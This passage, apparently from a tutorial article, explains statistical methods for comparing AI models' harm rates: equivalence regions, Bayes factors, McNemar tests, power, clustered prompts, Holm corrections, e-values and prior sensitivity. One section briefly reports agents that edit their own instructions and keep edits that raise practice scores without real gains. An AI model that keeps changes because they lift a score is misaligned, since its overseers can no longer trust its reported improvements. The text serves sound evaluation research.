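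A simpler rule uses the share of the posterior that lies inside the region instead of the interval. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) applied this rule with a threshold of 95% when it tested whether explanations written by a language model helped AI judges to answer correctly. The odds of a correct answer were an estimated 1.19 times as high with real explanations as with placebos, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 1.94. Only 43.1% of the posterior fell inside the region, so the study did not declare the two equivalent, although it described the result as consistent with no meaningful difference. It was right to leave the question open, because an interval that wide is also consistent with a considerable benefit.

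The simpler rule also avoids a problem with highest density intervals, which depend on the scale of measurement. A tester who works with differences in harm rates and one who works with odds ratios can reach different conclusions from the same posterior and equivalent regions. *The HDI + ROPE Decision Rule Is Logically Incoherent* criticises Kruschke's rule but offers a repair. The share of the posterior inside a given region is the same on either scale.

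### Intervals from small tests

An interval is useful only if it is wide enough to contain the true rate as often as its confidence level states. The usual 95% interval for a failure rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations are nearly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how well this interval works for small tests. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate.

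With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller tests. If an AI model passes or fails every question, the usual interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies certainty. Bayesian intervals with uniform priors and the non-Bayesian Wilson interval both came close to their stated level at every test size. When two AI models were compared on the same questions, the Bayesian intervals again did best on small tests.

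The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with true rates that were mostly high or mostly low, and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones and often did better.

"Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints" warns against the usual confidence interval for small tests, but for harm rates the number of failures matters more than the number of prompts. If an AI model's true harm rate is 1% and a tester runs 500 prompts, the usual 95% interval will contain the true rate only about 87% of the time, while a 95% Bayesian interval with a uniform prior will contain it about 96% of the time.

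However, estimating the difference doesn't require a prior. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends estimates with intervals over verdicts, but it uses confidence intervals, which come from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in a stated share of repeated tests. The paper acknowledges that one of its recommendations is evidence for Bayesian methods.

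### Estimating many harm rates together

Few real safety tests consist of 500 interchangeable prompts. A test may cover many policy areas, with several kinds of prompt in each and several outputs per prompt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a software package, HiBayES, for data with such layers. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, demonstrate it on correct answers to coding and reasoning questions, but the same steps apply to harmful outputs:

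1. For each AI model and each group of questions, treat the number of correct answers as the result of a fixed number of trials with an unknown success rate *p*.
2. Convert each rate to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value, so that effects can be added without pushing a rate below 0 or above 1.
3. Assume that the log odds for related groups cluster around a shared value. Each benchmark's value varies around that of its subject area, each subject area's around that of the AI model, and each AI model's around an overall average.
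4. Choose priors for the overall average and for the amount of variation at each level.
5. Have a computer draw thousands of combinations of all these unknowns from the posterior, check that separate runs agree, and read off an average and a 95% interval for each quantity of interest.

The third step makes each group's estimate depend partly on data from the other groups. Suppose harm rates vary around 3% across policy areas, and this knowledge counts as much as 100 earlier prompts with 3 failures. An area with 1 failure in 10 new prompts then gets an estimate of (3 + 1)/(100 + 10), or 3.6%. An area with 20 failures in 200 gets (3 + 20)/(100 + 200), or 7.7%. Both had an observed rate of 10%, but the estimate from the smaller sample moves much closer to the average. This pull toward the average is called shrinkage, and HiBayES estimates its strength from how much the groups vary.

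Luettgau and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four benchmarks. On DS-1000, a coding benchmark, the intervals were 47% to 53% for GPT-4o and 34% to 40% for Claude. On BoolQ, a reading benchmark, they were 80% to 83% for GPT-4o and 75% to 78% for Claude. Conventional significance tests also found both differences, but the intervals show that the gap in coding was much larger than the gap in reading.

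The layers matter for overall scores too. Claude got about 47% of 1,257 coding questions right and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. The HiBayES estimate lies midway between the two subject scores. Similarly, if a safety test had hundreds of prompts about drugs and a few dozen about weapons, the drug prompts would dominate the pooled score. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four ways of calculating uncertainty and found that those that ignored the layers gave biased estimates, which could make AI models appear to differ when they did not.

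If an AI model is dangerous in one narrow area and the test has few prompts there, shrinkage moves the estimate for that area towards the AI model's better average, which understates the danger. The intervals can also be too narrow. In a later AISI paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) simulated a similar layered analysis, and its 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

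The rule that Luettgau and colleagues suggest for reading the intervals is weaker than the method that produces them. They conclude that two AI models differ if their separate intervals do not overlap, and *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends the same, but this rule is too strict. In the invented test, the 95% intervals are 0.4% to 2.3% for A and 1.8% to 4.9% for B. Because these overlap, the result would count as inconclusive, although the probability that A has the lower rate is 0.987. Luettgau and colleagues also treat two AI models as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other, which can wrongly treat a lack of data as evidence of equivalence. A very small test of B, for example, would give an interval wide enough to contain A's. An interval for the difference itself, compared with a margin, avoids both mistakes.

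### Several outputs from one prompt

The invented test gave each prompt to each AI model once. Most AI models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may draw a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on another. In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated a separate probability for each prompt by running it up to 50 times and updating a beta prior with the results.

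In one study, researchers gave GPT-4o mini 100 harmful requests. With randomness switched off, so that the model always chose the most probable next word, it refused 98 of them. With randomness on, as in ordinary use, the most probable number of requests that it would refuse more than 95% of the time was 94. At least one request had a very low refusal rate. Running each request only once cannot distinguish a request that the model always refuses from one that it answers one time in ten.

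Many repeated trials are needed to show with confidence that a model almost always refuses a given prompt. With the prior that Longjohn and colleagues used, ten refusals in ten trials give a probability of only about 0.69 that the refusal rate for that prompt exceeds 95%, while fifty in fifty raise it to 0.98.

The researchers also compared GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano on 80 ordinary prompts, using a third AI model to pick the better answer. On average, the judge preferred GPT-4o mini with a probability between 51% and 53%, but on about 23 of the prompts it probably favoured GPT-4o mini at least 75% of the time. To save money, the researchers tried choosing each prompt by how much another output was likely to reduce the remaining uncertainty. This worked better than taking the prompts in turn for the preference comparison, but had no clear benefit for refusals, where most prompts gave similar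 results.

These intervals apply only to the chosen prompts. Running the same 80 prompts more times can make the interval arbitrarily narrow, but it doesn't show how the two AI models would compare on a new set of prompts.

### What defenders of the Bayes factor reply

Defenders of the Bayes factor object that estimation cannot support "no difference", since exact equality keeps a probability of zero whatever the data. Kruschke answers that his rule can accept the null value when the estimate is precise enough, but the rule accepts a region around that value, which can take a lot of data. Suppose A and B had each failed on 10 of the 500 prompts. The interval for the difference would run from −1.8 to +1.8 points, so a tester using a one-point margin would be undecided. Accepting equivalence would take about 1,500 prompts at the same failure rate. With the original 500, the Bayes factor would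 already be about 45 in favour of equality, although the uniform priors again inflate that figure.

Pointing out that no two AI models are exactly equal does not help much either. If the hypothesis of equality allows differences of up to a tenth of a point, the Bayes factor for the original data stays at about 3.6. If it allows differences of up to one point, the factor rises to about 8, but this raises the posterior probability of such a small difference to only 14%, because the uniform priors gave it just 2%. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)* (2019) sets out the formal link between the two methods and uses it to calculate Bayes factors from posterior draws.

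The defenders also object that the margin and the 95% threshold are conventions, like the boundaries on Jeffreys's scale. Kruschke largely agrees, writing in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation* that setting the limits of the region raises considerations like those for choosing a Bayes factor threshold. Pilditch used a region of two percentage points either side of zero to check whether ending a test early changed an AI model's score. Two of the comparisons with pass-or-fail scoring were undecided, but both counted as equivalent when the region was widened to match the test's target precision.

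Researchers can give reasons for the margin they choose. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which studied whether emotional content sways AI models' decisions, used a margin of three points because institutions tolerate differences of about that size or larger in lending, emergency triage and grading. But a margin that is reasonable for loan approvals may be far too generous for harmful outputs. With enough prompts, a three-point margin would count harm rates of 1% and 3% as practically equivalent, although one AI model fails three times as often as the other.

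For borderline cases, Kruschke recommends reporting how much of the posterior falls inside the region at several widths, in a textbook passage quoted in *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point (“Null”) Hypothesis*. For the invented test, about 5% of the posterior lies within half a point of zero, 14% within one point, 50% within two and 86% within three. Readers can then apply their own margin, but they still have to decide how much extra harm is too small to matter.

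## Limiting how often false claims of greater safety are made

A Bayes factor or a posterior interval describes one result. Neither shows how often a tester using the same method will announce that A is safer than B when it isn't. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson built their theory of testing on that frequency. They looked for rules that would keep anyone who followed them from being wrong too often over a long run of tests, rather than trying to work out how probable a hypothesis is. This approach appeals to people who check claims, such as a regulator or a customer who reads a dozen safety announcements a year.

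### Error rates and power

The warehouse clerk could label a crate North only if both bulbs are faulty. The clerk would then mislabel 1% of South crates, but would correctly label only 9% of North crates. If the clerk instead labeled a crate North whenever at least one bulb was faulty, the clerk would correctly label 51% of North crates but mislabel 19% of South crates. The clerk can calculate all four figures without knowing how many crates each factory supplied.

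In Neyman and Pearson's terms, the hypothesis the tester hopes to rule out (here, South) is the null hypothesis. Rejecting it when it is true is a type I error, and the significance level α is the highest probability of that error the tester will accept, usually 5%. Failing to reject it when it is false is a type II error, with probability β. The power of the test is 1 − β, the probability of detecting a difference that exists. Neyman and Pearson proved that if each hypothesis specifies the exact probability of every outcome, a test that rejects the null whenever the likelihood ratio is high enough has at least as much power as any other test with the same type I error rate.

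The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from what the null hypothesis predicts as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. A tester who rejects the null whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less will make a type I error at most 5% of the time, if they chose the procedure before seeing the data.

### Two p-values from 500 prompts

Suppose the null hypothesis is that A and B in the invented test have equal harm rates, and the tester treats their 5 and 15 failures as coming from two separate samples. The pooled failure rate is 2%, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.02 × 0.98 × 2/500), or 0.89 percentage points. The observed difference of 2.0 points is 2.26 standard errors from zero, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.024. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible results instead of approximating them with a normal curve, gives 0.039.

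A tester who has the full table can apply McNemar's test, which uses only the 14 one-sided failures. If the harm rates are equal, the probability that B has 12 or more of them is (91 + 14 + 1)/16,384 ≈ 0.0065. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives 0.013.

Pairing helps because some prompts draw harmful outputs from many AI models and others from hardly any. With separate samples, one model may get an easier set by luck. With shared prompts, much of that luck cancels out:

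variance of the difference = variance for A + variance for B − 2 × covariance.

Here the variances per prompt are 0.0099 and 0.0291 and the covariance is 0.0057, so pairing reduces the variance of the difference from 0.0390 to 0.0276. A tester who gave the two models different prompts would need about 700 prompts per model to get the same precision.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired analysis wherever practical. Anthropic's summary of that paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), reports that frontier models' scores on the same questions usually have a correlation between 0.3 and 0.7. The correlation in the invented test is 0.34, so other comparisons might gain more from pairing than this one.

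A report should also give the number of one-sided failures. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design scientific instruments, reports this count so that readers can see how few cases a difference depends on. It also uses the exact form of McNemar's test because the usual approximation is unreliable when there are few such cases. In the invented test, moving one prompt to make the split 11 to 3 would raise the p-value to 0.057, too high to claim a difference at the 5% level.

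### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks error rates can help assess the evidence from a particular test, as well as limit mistakes in the long run. On her account, a result is good evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have produced a less favorable result if the claim were false. She calls this property severity and assesses it separately for each claim one might draw from the data.

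The paired difference of 2.0 points has a standard error of 0.74 points. If A and B were equally safe, the test would have produced a smaller lead for A 99.6% of the time, so the claim that A has the lower harm rate has a severity of 0.996. The severity is 0.91 for the claim that A's rate is lower by more than one point, and 0.5 for the claim that it is lower by more than two. This result is poor evidence that the gap exceeds two points, because if the true gap were exactly two, half of all such tests would show a larger one.

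These numbers look like posterior probabilities, and would nearly equal them with a flat prior on the difference. Mayo interprets them as describing the test's ability to expose an error. She therefore also gives less weight to a result published because it was the most flattering of twenty comparisons between A and B, since such a search would probably have found an apparent advantage for A even if A were no safer.

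### Tests with a margin

Each claim that involves a margin *m* needs its own test. The easiest way is to compare the margin with a confidence interval for *d*, B's harm rate minus A's. For the paired data, the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points. The results below use a margin of one point.

| Claim | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A is safer (superiority) | Whole interval above 0 | Supported |
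| A is safer by at least the margin | Whole interval above *m* | Not supported |
| A is not worse by more than the margin (non-inferiority) | Whole interval above −*m* | Supported |
| A and B differ by less than the margin (equivalence) | Whole interval between −*m* and *m* | Not supported |

Equivalence tests usually use the 90% interval, here 0.8 to 3.2 points, because they combine two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests when a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than the old one and only needs to work about as well. Similarly, a developer that replaces B with a faster model may only need the new model to be about as safe as B.

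A tester can correctly report that a difference in harm rates is both statistically significant and too small to matter. Suppose two AI models each answer a separate set of 500,000 prompts, and their observed harm rates are 1.0% and 1.1%. The p-value is about one in a million. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.06 to 0.14 percentage points, so the two models also pass the equivalence test with a margin of half a percentage point.

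The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as evidence of equal safety. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared harmful responses from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, giving each prompt to only one of the two. After adjustment for prompt severity, the rates were 11.79% and 11.24%, with a 95% interval for the difference from −3.73 to +5.14 points. The study correctly concluded that its sample did not support a claim of difference. The sample would not support a claim of equivalence either, unless a gap of about four and a half points is considered unimportant.

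The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise they can widen it until the two models count as equivalent, and the test no longer limits the error rate to 5%.

### How many prompts a test needs

Before running a test, a tester can calculate how many prompts it needs for a given power. If A and B receive separate samples and have true harm rates *a* and *b*, the number for each is

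n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²,

where z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the power. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84. Detecting the difference between 3% and 1% then takes about 765 prompts per model. With 500, the power is only about 62%. Pairing would raise it to about 77% if one-sided failures were as common as in the invented test.

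Comparing models with lower harm rates requires much larger tests. Even a one-sided test, for which z₁ is 1.64, requires about 3,679 prompts per model to detect the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it requires about 37,000 per model.

Miller gives a more general formula that allows for pairing and for several answers to each question. In his worked example, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. That is reasonable advice for measuring capabilities, where scores are often far from 0 and 100%. But if two models have harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a one-sided, unpaired test with 1,000 prompts per model would detect the difference only about 36% of the time.

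Asking each question more than once also makes it possible to detect smaller differences. In another of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten.

A test with low power also exaggerates the differences it finds. With 500 prompts per model and no pairing, the observed gap in the invented test would have to be at least about 1.7 points to be significant. If the true gap were one point, every significant result in A's favour would overstate it by at least about 70%.

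### Prompts that come in families

All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but many safety tests consist of multiple rewordings of a few harmful requests. An AI model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so twenty versions provide less information than twenty unrelated requests.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula as

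design effect = 1 + ρ(*k* − 1),

where *k* is the average number of prompts in a family (a "cluster") and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

Suppose the 500 prompts were 25 scenarios with 20 wordings each, and the differences between A and B had a correlation of 0.2 within a scenario. The design effect would be 4.8, so the 500 prompts would be as informative as about 104 independent ones. The standard error would grow from 0.74 to 1.63 points, and the p-value would rise to about 0.22. Even a correlation of 0.05 would raise the p-value to 0.054.

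Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which use the data to estimate how much correlation between related questions affects precision. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10.

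*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) tested five AI models on 24 scenarios in which someone seeks help with dangerous or unethical biomedical work. It presented each scenario in 20 ways, for example as a role-play or as part of a dissertation, and gave every model all 480 prompts. The share of answers that contained detailed technical information ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 64.0% for Qwen 3.7 Max.

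The researchers then treated the 24 scenarios, rather than the 480 prompts, as their observations. For each pair of models, they calculated the difference in disclosure rate within every scenario. If neither model were safer, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. So they flipped the signs of the differences at random many times and counted how often the average gap was at least as large as the real one. DeepSeek V4 Pro disclosed details 12.5 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a p-value of 0.056. Treating the 480 prompts as independent samples would have given a p-value of about 0.0001.

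Other recent studies also combine related outputs into fewer observations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups all outputs and paraphrases from one prompt, which in one measurement turned 195 rows of data into 75 observations. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), which examines how harmful text in a prompt affects an AI model's other answers, uses ten independently drawn sets of content as the observations in its main test, however many outputs each set produced. With ten observations, a sign-flipping test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

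It isn't always obvious which observations are independent. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored 2,100 responses from three OpenAI models and averaged the scores within each conversation, giving 70 averages per model. This avoids counting ten turns of one conversation as ten observations. But the 70 conversations were five runs of each of 14 scenarios, so the number of independent observations per model may be closer to 14.

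With few clusters, the corrections become unreliable. *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters and reports that with 11 to 20, tests designed to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had 20 items with 84 outputs each. For one effect on harmful answers, the standard formula gave a p-value of 0.025, but repeatedly resampling the 20 items gave 0.18. The study kept 0.025 as its main result on the grounds that a few unusual resamples, with hardly any variation in harmful answers, had inflated the other figure. That may be true, but a result that depends so heavily on the method should be tested on more items before anyone relies on it.

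Clustering makes little difference when an effect is large and consistent. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a study of cultural blind spots in the safety of image generators, derived 10,709 prompts from 1,452 underlying harms. Averaging the results within 1,410 groups reduced its estimate of the main gap only from 0.82 to 0.80, still far larger than chance would explain.

### Many comparisons at once

A 5% error rate applies to a single comparison. If a tester compares two equally safe AI models in 16 policy areas and the results are independent, the probability of finding at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this probability at or below 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 16 comparisons the threshold is 0.0031, so the paired result from the invented test, with a p-value of 0.013, would no longer be statistically significant.

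Holm's correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and loses less power. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on, never letting an adjusted value fall below the one before it. Zhu and colleagues used it for the ten pairs among their five AI models. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed details 12.3 points less often than GPT-5.6-Sol, with an adjusted p-value of 0.036. This was the third largest of the ten, which Holm's method multiplies by three, so the unadjusted value must have been about 0.012. A Bonferroni correction would have raised it to 0.12. The comparison between Gemini and DeepSeek had the largest p-value, which Holm's method multiplies by one, so the clustering alone kept that difference from being significant.

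*NeutronGym* takes a simpler approach, reporting more than a dozen unadjusted p-values but telling readers to treat only those below 0.001 as confirmed. Either approach works only if the report discloses every comparison the testers made. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* describes the adoption of statistical methods in AI evaluation as uneven, although the tools already exist.

### E-values and when to stop

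Testers often look at results as they come in and stop once the answer seems clear. Ordinary p-values and confidence intervals are unreliable when used this way, because each look adds another chance of error. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulates tests of six equally accurate AI models in which the ranking is checked 200 times. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

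E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a nonnegative score whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The statistician Glenn Shafer interprets it as the winnings of someone who starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen developed the idea into a theory of "safe testing", and Aaditya Ramdas and Ruodu Wang later wrote a monograph on it. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of the past decade's reforms in statistics, calls this the period's most technically novel development.

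ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, uses a bet that suits the invented test. For each prompt on which exactly one of the two AI models fails, the bettor stakes half of their current money on that model being B. They multiply their money by 1.5 if it is and by 0.5 if it is A. Prompts on which the models have the same outcome change nothing. After 12 failures by B and 2 by A, the bettor has

1.5¹² × 0.5² ≈ 32.

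If the harm rates are equal, each bet is fair and the expected amount stays at 1. If A is less safe, the bettor loses money on average.

To reject the null hypothesis with an error rate of at most 5%, the tester waits until the e-value reaches 20. If a large crowd of bettors plays a fair game, each starting with one unit and quitting on reaching 20, the average amount per person cannot rise above 1, so at most 5% of them can ever reach 20. This result, Ville's inequality, holds over the whole game, so the tester can check after every prompt, stop when the money for testing runs out, or add more prompts if the result is close. In the invented test, the bettor would have passed 20 after eight one-sided failures if all were B's, and after 13 at the latest.

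Some Bayes factors are also e-values. The one-sided paired factor of about 24 is one, because under its null hypothesis a failure by only one model is equally likely to be A's or B's. It corresponds to a bettor who spreads an initial stake of one unit, according to the prior, over all probabilities above one half that such a failure is B's. The factor's expected value is even lower if A is the less safe model, so a factor above 20 rejects both "equally safe" and "A is less safe". The two-sided factor of 12 is below that threshold. The factor that treated the samples as independent lacks this guarantee, because it averages over unknown harm rates under the null hypothesis as well as the alternative.

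A test that lets the tester stop at any time gives weaker evidence from the same results. The reciprocal of an e-value works as a p-value that stays valid under repeated checking, so an e-value of 24 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.042, compared with 0.0065 from the one-sided exact test. The ordinary test is therefore better for a tester who is sure to run exactly 500 prompts and look once. The tester must also choose the bet's direction in advance. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that tracking bets in both directions with the same threshold doubles the permitted error rate.

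E-values are easy to combine. The product of independent e-values is an e-value, and so is the average of any two (*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*, 2025). In the invented test, multiplying the Bayes factors from two separate batches of prompts understated the evidence. The product still has an expected value of at most 1 if the two models are equally safe, so using it could cause the tester to miss a difference but would not increase the rate of false claims.

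### Betting tests in AI evaluation

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies a betting test to safety. The test is meant to let a regulator or developer check whether an AI model still behaves like the version that passed an earlier evaluation. It gives both versions the same prompts, scores their answers for toxicity and trains a small neural network to bet on the difference. It can also include a tolerance so that small changes do not trigger an alarm.

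The researchers fine-tuned three open AI models to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. False alarms stayed below 5% when the researchers compared an original model with itself. But the test detects any change in the distribution of toxicity scores, so an alarm alone does not show that the new version is more toxic.

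ZayxShawn studied AI agents that repeatedly edit their own instructions and keep any edit that raises their score on 40 practice problems. When no real improvement was available, these agents kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them did not help on fresh problems. Agents that kept an edit only when its e-value reached 20 kept almost none, and when the researcher planted one edit that did help, they kept it. The experiments used small models on mathematics and science questions, but a developer who tries many safety fixes and keeps whichever lowers the harm score faces the same risk. The threshold of 20 limits the chance of accepting a useless edit to 5%, but this limit applies to each edit separately, so someone who tests hundreds of useless fixes should still expect some to pass.

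Khosravi and Huo extend the method to whole leaderboards by combining bets on every pair of AI models. Their procedure discards each possible ranking once the evidence against it is strong enough and reports only what the remaining rankings have in common. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, construct confidence intervals that remain valid after every question. To save money, they also used earlier models' results to choose the most informative questions, but choosing at random sometimes worked better.

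*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) lists reasons to end a comparison early, including a clear difference, a difference inside the equivalence margin, and interim results that make a meaningful difference unlikely. Related prompts remain a problem for all of these methods. Betting on 20 wordings of one scenario would mean betting repeatedly on nearly the same event, so *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* recommends betting on one score for each independent group.

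### Error control without a prior

Bayesians object that a p-value does not measure evidence. Jeffreys complained that it depends on results that did not occur, which means it also depends on what the tester would have done in other circumstances. In the invented test, the one-sided exact p-value is 0.0065. If the tester had instead planned to add prompts until A had two one-sided failures, and B had 12 by then, the p-value would be 14/8,192, or 0.0017, even though every output was the same. The Bayes factor and the e-value are the same under both plans, so the objection applies to p-values but not to error control in general.

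A second objection is that more than 5% of published claims can be false even when the error rate is 5%. Suppose developers test 100 new AI models, of which 10 are safer than their predecessors and 90 are equally safe. With 80% power and a one-sided 5% level, they will correctly announce about 8 improvements and wrongly announce 4 or 5, so more than a third of the announcements will be false. To judge how likely a particular announcement is to be true, a reader also needs a prior estimate of how common real improvements are. The reader still needs that estimate if statisticians convert the p-value into an upper bound on the Bayes factor.

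Defenders of error control reply that nobody knows how many of the 100 models are safer, and that the 5% limit holds for each equally safe model regardless of that number. The limit also holds at any harm rate the two models share. Using an e-value requires choosing how to bet, and a Bayesian prior is one way to choose, but a bad choice only makes the evidence accumulate more slowly. By contrast, the carelessly chosen uniform priors in the independent-samples calculation produced a Bayes factor of 3.6 in favour of equality.

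The significance level is still a convention, but the choice matters less with e-values. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) notes that they can remain valid when someone chooses the level after seeing the data. A cautious regulator could therefore require an e-value of 100, while a customer with little at stake could accept 10, using the same published result.

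## How much the choice of prior changes the grade

A Bayesian comparison of A and B needs a prior for whether they are equally safe and a prior for how far apart their harm rates would probably be if they differed. Readers who disagree about the first prior can still use a published Bayes factor, because it doesn't include that prior and they can apply it to their own odds. But the factor does depend on the second prior, and readers who disagree with the tester about the likely difference in harm rates cannot correct for that by adjusting their odds.

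*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) notes that this can surprise people who are used to estimation, where the prior usually matters less as data accumulate. People also tend to learn about the Bayes factor as the number that updates prior odds, which suggests that only the odds are subjective. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) treats different priors on the rates as different hypotheses. "The harm rates differ, probably by less than a factor of three" and "the harm rates differ, perhaps by a factor of a million" are therefore separate claims. The same test results can favour the first claim over equal rates, but favour equal rates over the second claim.

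### One result under six priors

If we treat the totals from the invented test as independent samples, B's odds of failure are 15 to 485 and A's are 5 to 495. B's odds are 3.06 times A's, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 1.12. Its standard error is

√(1/5 + 1/495 + 1/15 + 1/485) ≈ 0.52,

so the estimate is z = 2.15 standard errors from zero, with a two-sided p-value of 0.032.

Equality fixes the log odds ratio at zero. For the hypothesis of a difference, suppose the tester chooses a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ. If the estimate is also roughly normal, the Bayes factor has a simple formula, which Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, uses to study its dependence on τ. The Bayes factor in favour of a difference is

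exp[(z²/2) × *k*/(1 + *k*)] / √(1 + *k*), where *k* = (τ / standard error)².

The second column of the table gives the odds ratio, in either direction, that has half the prior weight beyond it.

| Prior standard deviation | Median odds ratio under the prior | Bayes factor for a difference | Probability that A is safer, if the rates differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.97 |
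| 2 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 29 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 850 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 0.05 | 0.98 |

The first three priors are all defensible, and with each of them the results get the lowest grade on all four verbal scales. With the last prior, the same data favor equality by a factor of 19, which counts as strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale. Nobody believes that one AI model's odds of failure are 10²⁹ times another's, but a tester might choose a prior that allows for this because they think a very wide prior is neutral.

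A tester who checks only the estimate will miss this mistake, because widening the prior from 2 to 100 hardly changes the estimate (last column). Thorngren, Sing and Mukherjee (2025), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance*, found the same when they tested simulated data for an upward slope. When they widened the standard deviations of their priors from 2 to 1,000, the estimates stayed largely the same, but the Bayes factor for a slope fell from 2,465 to 9.89.

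The Bayes factor for a difference is highest when the prior standard deviation is 0.99. Its peak is exp[(z² − 1)/2]/z, which is 2.85 here, so no normal prior centred on zero can make these totals stronger evidence of a difference. A wide enough prior can, however, make them arbitrarily strong evidence of equality.

Lovric calls the prior width at which the evidence changes direction the flip point, and shows that it occurs where (1 + *k*) ln(1 + *k*) = z²*k*. Every result significant at the 5% level has one, at least in this simple normal setting, and Lovric concludes that Bayes factors are less objective than some of their advocates have claimed. In the main example, with 50 observations and z = 2, one analyst finds a Bayes factor of 1.2 in favor of a difference and another finds 1.5 in favor of equality. They disagree about the direction, but both should conclude that the data show very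 little. The disagreement matters more in another example, with 5,000 observations and a p-value of 0.05, where the factor ranges from 1.6 in favor of a difference to 20.7 in favor of equality, depending on the prior.

For the invented test, the flip point is a prior standard deviation of 5.1. A tester with a prior that wide would think there is an even chance that one model's odds of failure are more than 30 times the other's. Few people would defend that for two current AI models, so among normal priors the direction of this result is fairly secure, though the evidence is weak.

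### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

Jeffreys noticed in 1939 that p-values and Bayes factors diverge as samples grow, and the statistician Dennis Lindley made the problem famous in 1957. It arises as follows:

1. A tester gives two AI models a certain number of prompts each and finds a difference of 1.96 standard errors, so the p-value is 0.05.
2. Equality makes that result about a seventh as probable as the best-fitting difference does. This ratio, exp(−z²/2), is the same whatever the number of prompts.
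3. The hypothesis of a difference spreads its weight over a range of width τ. Only differences within a few standard errors of the estimate make the result probable, and their share of the weight is roughly proportional to the standard error divided by τ.
4. The Bayes factor for equality is therefore about (τ / standard error) × exp(−z²/2).
5. More prompts shrink the standard error but leave τ unchanged. At a fixed p-value, the Bayes factor for equality therefore grows without limit.

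The table shows how much evidence a p-value of 0.05 provides in tests of different sizes, assuming both models have harm rates of about 2% and the prior standard deviation is 1.

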